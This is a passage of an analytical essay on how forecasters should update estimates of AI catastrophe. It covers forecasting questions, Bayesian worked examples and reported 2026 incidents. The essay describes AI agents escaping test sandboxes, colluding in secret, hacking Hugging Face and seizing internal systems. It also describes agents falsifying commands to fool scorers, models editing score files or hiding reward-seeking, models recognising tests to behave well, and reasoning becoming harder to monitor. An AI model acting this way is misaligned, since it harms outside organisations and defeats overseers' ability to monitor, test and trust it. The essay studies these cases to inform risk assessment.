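The models have to show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely imitate it. The evaluating group decides for itself what counts as "effective". If several groups disagree, a panel of experts works out what most of them believe. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, or others the study's organizers choose, decide which groups are similar enough to METR to count.

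The three abilities differ greatly in difficulty. A model could meet the first with a good plan that it never carries out. One reader of the study's online summary found the third ambiguous. It could mean that a system pays several cloud companies to run copies of itself, so that the others keep running if one stops, or that it infiltrates secure private computing clusters and runs there, spread across many machines. Leading models need specialized hardware, so the reader thinks the second version would take a team of human engineers. If the skeptics (median forecast 1%) had the hard version in mind and the concerned group (25%) the easy one, some of the gap between their forecasts comes from different readings of the third ability rather than different views about AI.

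A question from McCaslin and colleagues covers power-seeking. It will resolve as "yes" if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI that they created, and that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has shown at least one of seven behaviors without human direction:

- taking a large amount of computing power
- opening or taking over a bank account or crypto wallet
- trying to manipulate people into acting for it
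- infiltrating the control system of a factory or of infrastructure
- obtaining or interfering with weapons
- spreading itself, or getting around limits that developers or users try to impose
- hacking

The developers can act by choice or because a regulator forces them to. The $5 million is what the AI cost to build, though the short summary of the question ("an AI (costing >$5M)") can easily be misread as giving the cost of disabling it. Rosenberg and colleagues used almost the same wording with a 2030 deadline and a $10 million threshold. The expert who suggested the idea had spoken of "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system". The finished wording does not require a conflict. A developer who switches off a system after a single hack, without any resistance, would satisfy it.

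An easier question, about deception by 2030, can resolve as "yes" in three ways, one of which is that a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its best systems behaved deceptively. Anthropic's 2025 report that Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals in tests arguably met that condition already. Anyone who had planned to raise their estimate of catastrophe on a "yes" would have had to do so because of behavior that few people outside the field noticed.

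### The events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* summarizes OpenAI's findings. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype, though agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed a limited amount of private data, but OpenAI said that customer data and the service were unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI detected unusual activity on July 19 and acknowledged its role on July 21.

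OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, alongside independent reports (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). For one of these, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

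Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, then listed her earlier mistaken assumptions in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had also assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but they already had a general method for getting answers, which they found within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), a short post with the same title as the investigation. The agents expected the automated scorer to check whether they had used the intended method, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool it.

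The attack was one episode in a longer series. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) traces the problem to May, when OpenAI was training a model to cooperate with other agents and to persist when a task seemed impossible. Some of the tasks really were impossible because they required internet access that OpenAI had forgotten to provide. Patel describes three groups of agents that communicated in secret, each forming after the previous one ended. The second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's own systems.

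On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", July 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an incident report on unsanctioned behavior by agents during cyber testing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites that report as describing an Anthropic incident in which agents manipulated people.

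### Which clauses the events meet

The Hugging Face attack is the best documented of these events, so it is the fairest one to compare with the wording.

| Clause | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reaches the conclusion | METR staff investigated how the agents behaved in one incident | Unclear |
| The model can plan its own replication | OpenAI started the agents, and Cotra's account includes no self-copying | Not shown |
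| It can acquire resources | Agents obtained credentials and ran code on outside servers | Probably |
| It can resist shutdown in the wild | Agents went unnoticed for days, which is different from resisting | Not shown |
| Real-world conditions | Hugging Face is a real company and was not part of the test | Yes |
| The AI cost at least $5 million (or $10 million) | Leading models cost far more than this | Almost certainly |
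| It shows one of the seven behaviors | Agents hacked a company outside their task | Yes |
| It does so autonomously | Nobody ordered the attack, but training had encouraged persistence and cooperation | Disputed |
| Developers try to disable or destroy it | OpenAI moved to contain the agents | Disputed |

The first five rows belong to the METR question and the last four to the power-seeking questions. On this evidence, the attack falls well short of the METR question's criteria. It comes much closer to meeting those of the power-seeking questions, but that depends on what "an AI system" means. If every running agent is a system, OpenAI disabled many of them. If the system is the trained model behind the agents, as the development cost suggests, OpenAI could stop every agent and still have the system on its servers. The companies' later pauses in training are separate evidence about how developers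 respond.

The power-seeking questions don't specify who decides the answers. McCaslin and colleagues posted several of their most informative questions on two forecasting websites, where the host decides. Until the host does, a question remains open, and a reader who says it has been settled is only giving an opinion.

The METR question does name a judge, but METR can only reach conclusions about what a company lets it see. Patel points out that the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the group of agents that took over part of OpenAI's systems, which he finds more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objects that OpenAI demanded very restrictive terms for access while taking credit for allowing an independent inquiry. The commenter wants investigators to have the kind of access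 that the US transport safety board has after a crash. Without it, a "no" in 2030 could mean either that models lack the three abilities or that nobody outside the company could check.

Judges also have to deal with false alarms. In November, after outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said an unnamed contact thought superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a network capacity problem. Someone who had written "I'll raise my estimate if AI takes down major systems" would have needed a rule for deciding whose explanation of the outages to accept.

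The attack also did far less damage than the disasters that skeptics had in mind. One of the 2023 "warning shot" questions requires an AI to cause more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage within three days.

### Three explanations

People who accept the same facts about the attack explain it differently. Some see early evidence of the danger that theorists predicted. Others see an ordinary engineering failure that the company caught and corrected. Still others see an artifact of the test, in which systems that a company had trained to hack and never give up behaved as trained.

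Each explanation implies a different likelihood ratio, and so a different updated estimate. The table uses invented numbers for someone whose initial estimate was 20%. The event is an attack of this kind by the end of 2026.

| Explanation | Chance of the event if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early evidence of danger | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
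| Ordinary engineering failure | 55% | 50% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Artifact of the test | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |

A person who thinks the three explanations equally likely would end at about 28%, the average of the last column.

The 2023 forecasts suggest a realistic range for such ratios. Yael, a concerned participant, would have raised an estimate of 22.9% to 30.5% if the METR question resolved as "yes", which implies a ratio of about 1.5. Blake, a skeptic, would have gone only from 0.20% to 0.22%, which implies a ratio of 1.1. Blake already thought a "yes" fairly likely (15%), so that result would have provided little new information. The median skeptic's tenfold rise implied a ratio of about 10.

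An event that has happened looks as though it was always probable, so anyone who fills in such a table after the attack faces the same problem as Fischhoff's students. Cotra, who takes the danger seriously, called the incident "far more severe than I expected", so 60% is probably too high even for people who expected trouble. But the change in the estimate depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and 15% against 5% also gives 3.

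It is harder to adjust what each explanation should have predicted.

People who see early evidence of danger in AI misbehavior should have expected more capable systems to hide it, and new forms of it to appear after developers stopped the old ones. Both happened on a modest scale. Some people who hold this view might also have expected agents to seek power or survival for their own sake, but these agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Defenders can reply that this is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, since it holds that gaining resources and avoiding interference are useful for almost any goal, however trivial. They have a point, though the theory would then have fitted an attack with nearly any motive.

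People who see the misbehavior as an engineering failure should have expected investigators to find specific faults, and Patel's account of the impossible training tasks fits that expectation. Barnett and colleagues had also called gaming the measure of success one of the most plausible risks, and the attack was a very large case of it. The evidence for "caught and corrected" is weaker. After the agents began to misbehave, OpenAI took a week or more to discover that its own models were behind the break-in, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The secret communication also resumed after each group of agents ended. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone would prevent another such incident.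 Engineering failures often recur, so this evidence counts against the claim of a quick repair more than against the claim of a fault.

People who think the misbehavior is an artifact of the test should have expected it only in tests that encourage it. The scenario Anthropic invented, in which models could kill someone to avoid an update, is such a test. The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation less well. ExploitGym encourages hacking because it measures hacking skill, but attacking an uninvolved company is not part of the test, and the trouble in May began in training rather than in a test of this kind. Still, the behavior of an agent that constantly practices hacking is weak evidence of how an agent that books flights would behave.

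Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two skeptics of apocalyptic claims about technology, argues that there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The essay accepts that the agents broke instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. On that view, volition matters less to an estimate of catastrophe than one might think, because a larger group of agents that disabled a hospital network while trying to raise a test score would harm patients even if the agents had no real intentions.

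A tripwire written now could help to distinguish the explanations. It might read, "By 31 December 2027, an outside investigator will report that AI agents doing ordinary paid work, not security testing, broke into a system that their task did not cover." Someone might give this a 60% chance if the July attack was early evidence of danger, 35% if it was an engineering failure and 10% if it was an artifact of the test. If they initially considered the three explanations equally likely, a "yes" would raise "early evidence" to 57% and reduce "artifact" to 10%. A "no" would reduce "early evidence" to 21% and raise "artifact" to 46%. "Engineering failure" would stay at a third either way, because 35% is also the average of the three chances. Testing that explanation would require a different prediction, such as whether secret communication among agents will recur after OpenAI announces a fix.

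### Who said they would update, and who did

The 22 participants in the 2023 study made the clearest advance commitments. The Forecasting Research Institute published their answers under aliases such as "Blake", so only the institute could ask them what they think now.

Participants' written reasons show how much a commitment can depend on details the question left out. James, a skeptic, thought that a "yes" on the METR question wouldn't necessarily lead to disaster. The models might only barely have the abilities, might never use them or harm anyone, and might not be able to improve themselves, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants would have become less worried after a "yes". Zoe reasoned that it would show that evaluators were good enough to reveal the behavior by 2030. Riley thought that a better policy response and faster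 AI progress might cancel out, and didn't know which would have the larger effect.

Zoe's reason doesn't apply to the events of July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were behind it, so the attack is little evidence in favor of evaluators. Someone who reasons like Zoe should have written two conditional estimates, one for danger that evaluators discover and one for danger that a victim discovers.

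Among named people, Cotra has gone furthest in saying publicly where she was wrong. Her list of five mistakes includes no probability of catastrophe, so it shows that her picture of AI systems changed but not how much her estimate did, if at all. She also writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She could believe that and still think a takeover unlikely, if she thought the remaining steps were hard. Her post does provide a dated account of what an informed person had believed a few weeks earlier, which a probability alone would not.

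Yudkowsky and Soares could not have raised their estimates much. Kraus attributes an estimate of 99.5% to Yudkowsky, and even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that by only a third of a percentage point.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", with damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack on that scale would easily pass the 2023 threshold for a warning shot. But he forecast only what the agents could be capable of, so a year without such an attack would not contradict him.

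### What a clean record is worth

A few years without incidents of misbehavior would be weaker evidence of safety if AI systems can tell when someone is testing them, because a system that would break the rules elsewhere may behave well during the test.

Suppose someone estimates a 30% chance that a new system is untrustworthy. A safety test catches 80% of untrustworthy systems and wrongly flags 5% of trustworthy ones. If the system passes, the estimate falls to 8%. Now suppose that untrustworthy systems recognize that they are being tested three times in four, and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 20% of them, and a pass lowers the estimate only to 27%.

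A failed test still means a lot. It would raise the estimate to 87% if systems could not recognize tests, and to 63% if they recognized three in four. The gap between 63% and 27% is what makes the evidence asymmetric. (If untrustworthy systems recognized every test, a pass would raise the estimate very slightly, to 31%, because only trustworthy systems would ever set off the false alarm.)

The 2026 evidence includes agents that attacked Hugging Face even though they knew they were in a test and had studied how its scorer worked. Their knowledge affected what they tried to hide. Cotra found that in about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an agent had made it look as though it was running one command while it ran another. These trials were mostly small and fairly obvious. They were aimed at the automated scorer, but a human reviewer would read the same records. She warns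 that more thorough falsification would be harder to detect. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering older records in the week they examined, but they can't rule out that it happened later.

So a company's report of a clean record is weaker evidence than it would have seemed in 2025. This also affects the 2023 forecasts, because the median concerned participant's drop of 2.2 points on a "no" to the METR question depends on the assumption that somebody would have seen the feared abilities if they had appeared. A participant who now doubts this should lower their estimate less on a "no" and consider a "yes" less likely than before.

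Someone writing a tripwire can reduce the problem by choosing evidence that the agents can't reach. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, which didn't depend on the agents' transcripts. Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of a plan, though a model can learn to leave things out. Victims can only report attacks they notice, so a year without any reports should lower an estimate a little, and by less if the agents have become better at hiding.

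## Interpretability and alignment progress as a test

Hugging Face's logs recorded what OpenAI's agents did to its servers, but no log can show a plan that an agent hasn't acted on. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might reveal such a plan. Many people say that progress in interpretability would lower their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. The concerned group of 2023 also preferred questions about alignment to most others.

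"Interpretability gets good" is still too vague to serve as a test. Researchers at Anthropic found the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models and amplified it until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. That was a real success, but it is little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A usable test has to specify what researchers must detect, in which models, how often they must succeed, and who checks.

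### A goal for 2027

The best-known dated target comes from Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped eventually for something like a brain scan for models, with a high probability of finding faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power, or vulnerability to jailbreaks.

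The target has a date but leaves most other terms open. A method that catches 55% of problems and one that catches 95% both detect "most", though the first misses nine times as many. A method could also catch the minor problems and miss deception. Amodei doesn't say which models count, how many false alarms are acceptable, or who decides. "By 2027" could mean by the start of that year, less than three months away as of October 2026, or by its end. A news article, Gülen's (2025) *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, loosens the wording further. It describes a goal of reliably detecting most model problems but omits the condition that interpretability should do the detecting, so ordinary testing would count.

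Anthropic's 2027 target for interpretability is a goal, not a forecast. In the essay where he described it, Amodei forecast that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Someone who shares that view shouldn't raise their estimate of catastrophe much if Anthropic misses the goal. Amodei worried that powerful AI would come first, because he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

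The essay also describes an exercise that could become a proper test. One team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, and other teams tried to find out what was wrong with it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. An outside group could do this on a larger scale:

"By 31 December 2027, an outside group will secretly train flaws into 25 of 50 copies of a company's best model. Researchers who can inspect the copies' internal workings, but can't prompt them, will identify at least 20 of the 25 and wrongly flag no more than two of the other 25."

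Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and the chance of success at 25% if anybody runs the test, might write 14% for a success and 22% for a failure. Weighted by the chance of each result, these average to 20%. A person who suspects that planted flaws are easier to find than accidental ones should write numbers closer together.

### Words the model hasn't written

The best evidence on progress toward the 2027 goal is probably *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper Anthropic researchers published in July 2026. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, translates such a list into words the model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never does.

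To build the lens, they measured how a small change in the numbers at one layer (h) changes the numbers at the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying a model's state at that layer by J estimates what that state contributes to the final layer. The model's output step then turns the estimate into a ranked list of words.

The words seem to play a part in the reasoning. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared among the words partway through, although neither the question nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers.

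The lens also revealed some misconduct. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens's readings. In another test, the researchers' colleagues had trained a model to seek high scores from the flawed programs that grade models during training, and to conceal this aim. "Reward" or "bias" appeared in its readings even when the question was 17 times 23, and neither word ever appeared for a model without the planted aim. However, someone auditing a new model would not know which words to look for, as the researchers did here.

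Their most disturbing result came from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". It wrote that the situation was a test in only 3% of the new runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (about 7%). If the runs were independent, a tester who saw no attempts in the first 180 could have been 95% sure that the true rate was below 1.7%. In the other 167 runs the model still declined, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Removing that many patterns could also have disturbed its judgment in other ways, so 7% is not necessarily how often it would attempt blackmail if it believed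 the situation was real.

The researchers consider the lens a useful addition to auditing but don't claim that monitoring these words would be sufficient. It finds only concepts that have a single-word name, and some of its readings make no sense. Well-practiced behavior can also bypass this part of the model. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's internal state, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A model that had practiced sabotage for long enough might carry it out just as automatically.

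The paper gives reasons both to lower and to raise an estimate of catastrophe. Researchers can now see some intentions that a model doesn't write down. This is the kind of progress Amodei hoped for, though it falls well short of reliably detecting most problems. The paper also gives a quantified example of why clean test records are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Together, these findings probably lower the estimate slightly.

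Outsiders can check part of this. Anthropic released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. But outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal workings, so they have to trust Anthropic's report of the readings from Claude.

### Doubts inside the field

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has lowered his expectations for the field. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) wrote that current research would not produce highly reliable ways to judge the safety of superintelligent systems, through interpretability or anything else. He still thought the work worthwhile as one layer of defense among several. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin called the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

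One reason for doubt is how much of a model remains to be understood. By 2025 Anthropic had found about 30 million recognizable concepts in a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small one might contain a billion or more, which would make the known share 3% at most. It is also much harder to show that a model contains no deceptive plan than to find one, because researchers who understand 99% of a model could still miss a plan in the remaining 1%.

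In December 2025 Nanda's team stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team now prefers work it can check on today's models and connect to a specific safety goal. One influence was Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where the simple method of pushing the model's internal state in one direction worked better than more complex ones.

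The pivot should raise the estimate of someone who was counting on full understanding. It also makes later news easier to misread. Suppose someone wrote in 2024, "My estimate will halve if interpretability succeeds", meaning a complete account of how a model works. By 2026 the field was producing more practical successes, partly because some of its researchers had chosen goals they could reach. Halving the estimate now would be a mistake, because these are not the kind of success the person meant.

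Imperfect methods can still be useful in combination. Suppose behavioral tests miss 30% of untrustworthy models and internal readings miss 40%. If the misses are unrelated, only 12% of untrustworthy models pass both. If every untrustworthy model that passes the behavioral tests also passes the internal ones, 30% pass both and the second method adds nothing. So a person who finds Nanda's layers of defense reassuring should want to know how often the layers fail together, and should change their estimate of catastrophe less until someone has measured it.

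### A chain of thought that is harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their reasoning as they work, and companies monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. In March 2026, OpenAI released encouraging results about this monitoring. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase, and that the models mostly failed to follow them. Models that can't control their reasoning in these simple ways would presumably also struggle to keep a plan out of it.

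Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's chain of thought. The trade publication Forkast reports that the rate at which models control their reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The test appears to be the same kind as the one in March.

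OpenAI takes the trend seriously but gives some reasons not to be alarmed. The worrying results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, and it found no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

Astra also uses a "looped" design, in which a model runs its text through some of the same layers repeatedly so it can do more of its thinking before it writes. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

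How far Astra should raise someone's estimate of catastrophe depends on what they expected. In mid-2025, according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers put their names to a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Someone who read it and gave a 70% chance that monitoring would get much worse by the end of 2026 had already accounted for most of the bad news. If their estimate of catastrophe was 20%, they might write in advance that they would raise it to 22% if monitoring got much worse and lower it to 15.3% if it didn't. Someone who thought the March result had settled the matter should raise their estimate by more.

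The March result is also a rare case where a reassuring finding can be checked against the next generation of models. It held for 13 models and apparently stopped holding within six months. That's only one case, and a finding that models lack an ability is less likely to last, because models usually gain abilities. A method for making models honest could last longer. It's also unclear whether the Jacobian lens will carry over to newer models, since the Anthropic researchers tested it on models without loops. If a version of it can read a looped model as well as it read Sonnet 4.5, the loss of readable reasoning will matter less.

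### Machines that fix other machines

Alignment may also be getting easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do alignment research on ten faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small open model, and tested them for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

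The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once. Chen and colleagues combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so that an agent couldn't succeed by training for a single test. Each agent also had to write a short paper on its method. The system froze the paper before the agent saw any result, so that nobody could invent a rationale afterwards.

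The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, they closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair. The 28 human researchers submitted ideas but couldn't revise them after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by chance.

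A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, though in most of those cases agents were rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. All ten winning methods somewhat lowered the models' scores for following instructions, by around 10 to 12 points for half of them. These drops were within the margin of error, but the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

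In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability). After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues claim that automated alignment work could soon be practical for faults that researchers already understand and can measure. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They name rare or unknown faults as a gap, since agents can't train against a fault that has no test, and they expect progress to slow when faults appear only after days of independent work. Groups of agents are another gap. In a study summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents found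 more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Whether success carries over

Catastrophe would presumably come from systems much more capable than today's, so a success on today's models should lower an estimate only to the extent that it would carry over to those systems. This applies even to people who reject Yudkowsky and Soares's "first try" argument.

Consider Ruth and Samir, who both put the chance of catastrophe at 20% before August 2026 and both accept everything Chen and colleagues found. They agree that the risk is 5% if methods like these will also work on far more capable systems, and still 20% if they won't. With c as the chance that the methods carry over:

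new estimate = c × 5% + (1 − c) × 20%

Ruth and Samir both read the paper correctly, but they disagree about how likely its result is to carry over to stronger systems. Ruth thinks that lying and power-seeking will be much the same faults in a stronger system, so she gives the result a 60% chance of carrying over and lowers her estimate of catastrophe to 11%. Samir thinks the dangerous faults will appear only once a system can gain from them, so he gives it a 10% chance and lowers his estimate to 18.5%.

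Ruth's nine-point fall implies that her estimate should have risen if the agents had failed. If she thought before August that they had a 60% chance of succeeding, then by the averaging rule a failure should have raised her estimate to 33.5%. People who say they always expected alignment to be easy can't also claim a large update when it goes well.

Further results on today's models won't do much to settle this disagreement. A test of carry-over might:

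"By 31 December 2028, outside testers will take a training method that researchers finalized in 2026 and apply it to a model that scores at least ten points higher on Epoch's index than the one the researchers built it for. After the usual further training, the new model will keep at least half of the improvement."

Ten points is five times the difference between Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8. Suppose both agree that the gains have a 90% chance of lasting if the methods also work on far more capable systems and a 30% chance if they don't.

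| | Estimate now | Chance that the gains last | If they last | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 11% | 66% | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Samir | 18.5% | 36% | 16.3% | 19.8% |

If the gains don't last, the gap between Ruth's and Samir's estimates shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.4, because Ruth loses most of her reason for optimism. If they do last, the gap grows slightly, to 8.5. Samir's estimate would hardly change, since he thinks the gains could last for a generation or two and still vanish in a system strong enough to benefit from hiding its faults.

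To change his estimate, Samir would need to see a result that he considers very unlikely unless the methods carry over. For instance, the gains might last through a sudden jump in ability without any adjustment to the method, and remain when testers suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If Samir thought this result had a 60% chance when the methods carry over and a 5% chance when they don't, seeing it would lower his estimate from 18.5% to about 11%. He would give himself only about a one in ten chance of seeing it, so he can reasonably keep his current estimate for now.

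### "No aligned AGI by 2070"

One question in the interview study by McCaslin and colleagues was meant to address success directly, and the experts found it particularly informative. It resolves as "yes" if, by 2070, no artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists that meets criteria for both ability and alignment. To meet them, a system must, among other things, answer hard questions in many subjects and program well. It must also do well on state-of-the-art alignment tests, and surveys must indicate that experts believe it is aligned.

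Because the question is worded negatively, a "yes" could mean either that nobody has built AGI or that AGI exists but none of it is aligned. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% without AGI, 50% with only unaligned AGI, and 5% if some AGI is aligned. Someone who gives these outcomes probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% should estimate the chance of catastrophe at 38% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no". Someone who gives them 45%, 5% and 50% should estimate it at 6% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no", so the answer would barely change their estimate. It would be better to ask separately whether AGI exists and whether any of it is aligned.

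A "no" is ambiguous too. One system that meets the criteria is enough, even if ten others running at the same time don't. The tests would also have to be much better than today's, because Sonnet 4.5's clean record on blackmail depended heavily on its recognizing that it was being tested.

The survey is meant to catch what the tests miss, but the experts would get much of their information from those same tests. A system that fooled the tests would probably fool the experts too, so the two criteria are far from independent. Expert opinion also changes for reasons unrelated to the system, and many of the best-informed experts may work for the company that built it. One reasonable defense of the survey is that nobody writing a question in 2022 or 2023 could name the right tests for 2070, whereas experts in 2070 could take new evidence into account. The survey would be harder to sway if the organizers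 excluded the developer's employees and asked the other experts, before the system existed, which findings would convince them that it wasn't aligned. The organizers could later ask whether anyone had looked for those findings, and what they found.

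## Moves by governments and companies as a test

An alignment method that works will lower the risk only if developers use it, and wait for it if it isn't ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on what developers and the societies that govern them choose to do, so it is a mistake to treat AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he's right, every p(doom) includes a forecast of how companies and governments will behave, and news about their behavior should change the estimate.

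### Three updates in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues published the reasons of the three concerned participants who lowered their estimates because of how policymakers and the public responded after the release of GPT-4:

| Before | After | Reason | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | Public opinion had shifted, and leading figures had signed a statement, so a slowdown seemed more likely | 3.5 |
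| 25% | 20% | People had taken the risk more seriously than the participant expected | 1.3 |
| 21% | 18% | The participant hadn't included regulation before, and now thought the EU and US somewhat likely to adopt rules that help | 1.2 |

The last column shows how many times more probable the news must be in futures that avoid catastrophe than in futures that don't. A ratio of 3.5 is high for a public statement, since leading figures might sign one because the world is recognizing the danger in time or because the danger is great. The participant who went from 25% to 20% reasoned more carefully, comparing the response with "fairly high" expectations, but apparently had not written those expectations down. The participant who ended at 18% was mostly correcting an omission, which no tripwire could have caught.

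The participant who halved an estimate hoped for coordination and for a slowdown or halt in research on AI abilities. A dated version of that hope could have read:

"By 31 December 2026, the leading AI companies will have slowed or stopped training under an agreement that someone other than the companies can enforce."

Suppose the participant gave this a 40% chance and, starting from the new estimate of 30%, wrote 15% if it happened and 40% if it didn't. In late November 2026 Amodei was still asking for a law to control the pace of development, so the answer looks like "no" and the estimate should go back up to about 40%. The participant could object that such an agreement was never likely, perhaps a 10% chance. Its absence would then raise the estimate only to 31.7%, but it becomes hard to say what justified the fall from 60%. (Maybe the participant expected the slowdown after 2026, which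 is a good reason to write the date down.)

Hopes for regulation were met more fully in Europe than in the United States. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). In the US, California and New York passed laws on advanced AI. At the federal level, safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction" and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, according to Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026).

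One skeptic also lowered an estimate in response to policy, from 3% to 2%, partly because restrictions on open-source work seemed likely to make the technology stagnate. That reason has not held up, since nearly three years later Anthropic described "rapid advances" in AI over the same period.

### What a promise is worth

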